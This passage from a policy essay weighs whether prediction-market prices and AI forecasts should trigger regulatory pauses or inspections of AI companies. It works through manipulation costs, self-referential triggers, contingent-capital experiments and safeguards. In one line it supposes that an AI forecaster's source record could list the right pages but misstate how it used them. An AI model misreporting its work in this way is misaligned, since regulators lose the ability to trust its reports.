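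The agency could wait to see whether the price fell back, but on Manifold more than half of the effect of random bets remained after 60 days. Most past cases also come from markets whose prices were not used to make decisions. Once a price can halt a company's work, more people have a reason to manipulate it, so a 40 per cent estimate of the chance of manipulation based on older markets would be too low.

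### What it costs to set off a trigger

If the price starts at the true probability t and a manipulator moves it to p in the logarithmic market described earlier, her expected loss is

b × [ t log(t/p) + (1 − t) log((1 − t)/(1 − p)) ].

If she moves the price from 0.10 to 0.30, her expected loss is about 0.116b. With b = $100,000, she pays about $25,100 for contracts worth $13,500 on average, so she expects to lose $11,600. The table gives the cost of some other attacks, before other traders respond.

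| Purpose of the attack | True probability | Price after the attack | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a trigger at 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 | $7,200 |
| Reach it despite a 40 per cent discount | 0.10 | 0.35 | $16,800 |
| Keep a real danger just below the trigger | 0.30 | 0.24 | $940 |
| Make a real danger look minor | 0.30 | 0.10 | $15,400 |

These sums would be trivial to a rival that expected to gain $10 million from a month's pause. The sponsor would have to raise b to about $86 million for the move from 0.10 to 0.30 to cost $10 million, and would then risk losing up to $198 million on a single contract.

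The reverse attack is more worrying, partly because a missed danger may do far more harm than an unnecessary pause. A company that knows its risk is 0.30 can push the price below the trigger for $940, and a fall from 0.30 to 0.24 looks much less suspicious than a price that triples overnight. If other traders corrected the price every day, the company could repeat the attack daily for a year for about $340,000. If its test results are secret, few traders will know that the price needs correcting.

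Other traders can defeat an attack when they recognise it, and Hanson and Oprea expect the prospect of profit to attract more traders. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* describes a trader who put $250,000 into trying to push through a proposal that would have sold him $50,000 of the organisation's tokens below the market price. He bid as if approval would double the organisation's value, others traded against him, and the proposal failed. Those traders could compare his bids with the token's ordinary market price, but nobody can look up the true chance of an AI incident.

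### When the trigger changes the price

A rule that triggers action at a set price can make the price uninformative, even without manipulators. Suppose the chance of an incident is 0.40 if a company carries on and 0.10 if it pauses, and a price of 0.25 or more forces a pause. The contract is worth 0.10 if traders expect a pause, which is too low to cause one, but 0.40 if they don't, which is high enough to cause one. So no price can match the chance of an incident once the company responds to that price.

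*Contingent Capital* (Prescott, 2011) analyses this problem in bank bonds that turn into shares when the bank's share price falls too low. If conversion makes existing shares more valuable, there may be no consistent price, as in the AI example. If it makes them less valuable, there may be several consistent prices. In one example, a bank worth 2.8 owes 1 and has a single share. The debt converts into a second share if the price is 1.5 or lower. If traders expect conversion, each share is worth 1.4, so the debt converts. If they don't, the single share is worth 1.8, so the debt doesn't convert.

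Laboratory tests confirmed that this causes mistakes. The Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018) describes experiments in which students traded an asset worth between $2 and $8. In some sessions, a median price below $5 automatically changed the asset's value by $2. In others, students playing regulators saw the price and decided whether to make the change. Both methods worked well when the asset's value was far from $5 but often made mistakes when it was close. For some values, the automatic trigger was wrong more than half the time.

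*Fixed Prices and Regulatory Discretion as Triggers for Contingent Capital Conversion* (Davis and Prescott, 2017) found that human regulators made fewer errors than a fixed price trigger when the action lowered the asset's value, but more errors when the action raised it. A pause that reduces the risk of an incident resembles the second case, because it moves the price back to the safe side of the trigger. However, these experiments had no manipulators, who would find a fixed rule easier to exploit.

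Abaluck would ask for the chance of disaster if work continues, so that the forecast doesn't have to account for a pause it might cause. This wording suits AI forecasters, but a market that uses it refunds trades if work pauses, so a manipulator who pushes the price high enough to trigger a pause loses no money.

Prescott also considers a sliding scale, where the action grows gradually with the signal. For example, an agency could assign more inspectors as the forecast rose, instead of doing nothing at 0.24 and halting all work at 0.25. An attacker would then gain little by moving the forecast slightly.

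### Advice, inspections and votes

An official who reads a forecast as background can use one from almost any source, including a leak or a possible attack, if she treats it as unverified. She should not count it as confirmation of a report that may rest on the same source. This use is safe partly because the forecast may not affect any decision, but that also limits its value. Samotsvety's *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021) argues that a market that doesn't change decisions will normally have negligible impact, however accurate it is.

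Using a forecast to prompt an investigation is more promising. Suppose an incident would cause $1 billion in damage, and a $250 million pause would certainly prevent it. The pause is worthwhile only if the chance of an incident is above 0.25, so the agency has to know whether the price should be 0.22 or 0.30. A $1 million inspection with a 50% chance of preventing the incident is worthwhile if the chance of an incident is above 0.002. The agency should therefore inspect even if it thinks the whole rise was manipulation and the true chance is still 0.10.

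An agency can use a forecast to trigger an inspection despite leaks, copied prices and many false alarms, because inspectors look at the company's own records and base any later order on what they find. Abaluck's reasoning also favours this use, since he accepts that his forecasts would show that some action is needed but not which one. But his plan puts the pause before the human audit, and an agency that doesn't know where a forecast came from has good reason to audit first unless the danger is immediate.

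A rival could still spend $11,600 to make the agency waste $1 million, so the agency should be free to stop responding after repeated false alarms. It should also inspect some companies at random, because otherwise a company could avoid inspection by holding its price down.

A forecast could also be one vote among several. Suppose an agency pauses a company's work when at least two of three signals indicate high risk: a market price, an AI forecast and an inspectors' report. If each signal gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the agency will pause work by mistake 2.8 per cent of the time. If the AI forecaster copies the market price, that rate rises to 10 per cent and the inspectors' report no longer affects the decision. The agency can therefore accept a forecast of unknown source here only if it can show that the other signals don't share that source.

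If a forecast triggers a pause automatically, nobody checks it first, so the agency must already know who could have influenced it and what evidence they used. An anonymous market price on AI safety does not meet that standard, even if most of the traders are honest. A forecast by named assessors or AI evaluators working from audited records comes closer, although planted or missing records could still mislead them.

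### What safeguards cost

Averaging the price over a week makes a brief attack less useful. If other traders restored the price every day, a manipulator would need seven pushes to keep it near 0.30, at an expected loss of about $81,400. If they left it alone, one push would last all week and averaging would add nothing to her expected loss. Averaging also delays real warnings. If genuine news raised the price from 0.10 to 0.40, the weekly average would take three and a half days to reach 0.25.

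MetaDAO's markets already work in a similar way, using a rule that compares average prices and requires a margin of 3 per cent, according to Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*. But Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer (2022) found in *TWAP Oracle Attacks* that attacking the average prices used by some cryptocurrency programs can cost less than people had assumed.

Averaging over longer periods also has diminishing returns. *Assessing the Effectiveness of the 4pm Fix Benchmark*, by Evans, O'Neill and colleagues, studied a widely used exchange rate calculated from trades around 4 p.m. Lengthening the calculation period to five minutes made the rate more robust but harder for traders to match. *To fix or not to fix the fix* concludes that an even longer period would bring only limited gains.

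*Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Huang and Shoham) suggests limiting how far the price can move at one time. This would slow a manipulator who doesn't care about losses, but it would slow an honest trader with urgent news just as much.

Requiring traders to identify themselves and declare their interests could help an agency judge the price. In Choo and colleagues' experiment, managers adopted the best policy in 59 per cent of rounds when they knew manipulators were present and in 43 per cent when they only suspected it. But an employee who would have traded anonymously on a worrying test result may then stay silent, while a determined manipulator can trade through a friend. An exchange could keep the names secret from the public and the traders' employers, but frightened staff would have to trust it to do so.

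Sealed source records would let forecasters describe their evidence without publishing it. Abaluck's evaluators would produce such records for regulators. An agency could also ask human forecasters for them, and open them before acting. People with stolen files would probably lie or stay away, so the agency would lose some accurate forecasts along with the illicit ones. A company facing a pause would also want to see the record, and a court might grant it access, so the agency would find it harder to promise that the record would stay sealed. An AI forecaster's record might list the right pages but misstate how it used them.

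Human review can catch a copied price or an obvious attack, but reviewers may also discard good forecasts, as the managers in Choo and colleagues' study did. In the experiments the Cleveland Fed describes, regulators who could pay to wait for better information did so too often. Reviewers with their own information can also mislead traders. When regulators learned the asset's true value only half the time, traders tended to assume that the regulators always knew it, and errors were frequent. A deadline for the review, with a short pause if reviewers miss it, would limit delay, but some of the pauses would be mistaken.

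### Do other advisers reveal their sources?

Defenders of markets can reply that officials already rely on advice of uncertain origin, so it would be unfair to reject a market price for the same fault. An expert on a panel might repeat what a friend at an AI company told her, a lobbyist might not name the client behind an argument, and a company's safety report might leave out the tests that went badly.

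Panels also lose information. The law professor Cass Sunstein writes in the *New York University Law Review* that people in groups may keep quiet about what they know because they take others' views as evidence or because they fear disapproval. This silence can amplify a group's errors.

Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu compared groups with markets in *Too Much Trust in Group Decisions* (2020). In their first experiment, which Ober (2020) explains in *Trust the Power of Markets*, students chose a candidate for a management job either by talking face to face or by trading online. Groups did better when their members' interests agreed, and markets did better when those interests conflicted. The students trusted groups more in both cases. Decisions about AI usually involve conflicting interests, so an official may well trust groups too much and markets too little.

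The comparison between market prices and other imperfect advice has limits. An official can question a panel member, ask for her evidence and find out who employs her, and can often penalise a company for a false report. Someone with a hidden interest has one vote on a panel of ten, but in a market their influence grows with the money they are willing to lose. Even with a lobbyist's letter, agencies don't normally halt a company's work without checking what the letter says. So the comparison is a good reason to read market prices alongside other imperfect advice, but it doesn't support letting a price trigger action automatically.

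A market may also lead bettors to pressure the other sources. Goodell Ugalde's *How Markets Price Reality* describes an Israeli journalist, Emanuel Fabian, who published what he considered a minor update about a missile strike and then learned that a bet worth more than $23 million depended on it. People with that much at stake have a reason to pressure reporters, and would have the same reason to pressure experts and inspectors whose reports settle contracts about AI. Goodell Ugalde recommends public investment in forecasting that doesn't involve betting. That would remove the bettors' motive, but companies would still have their own reasons to influence the forecasters.
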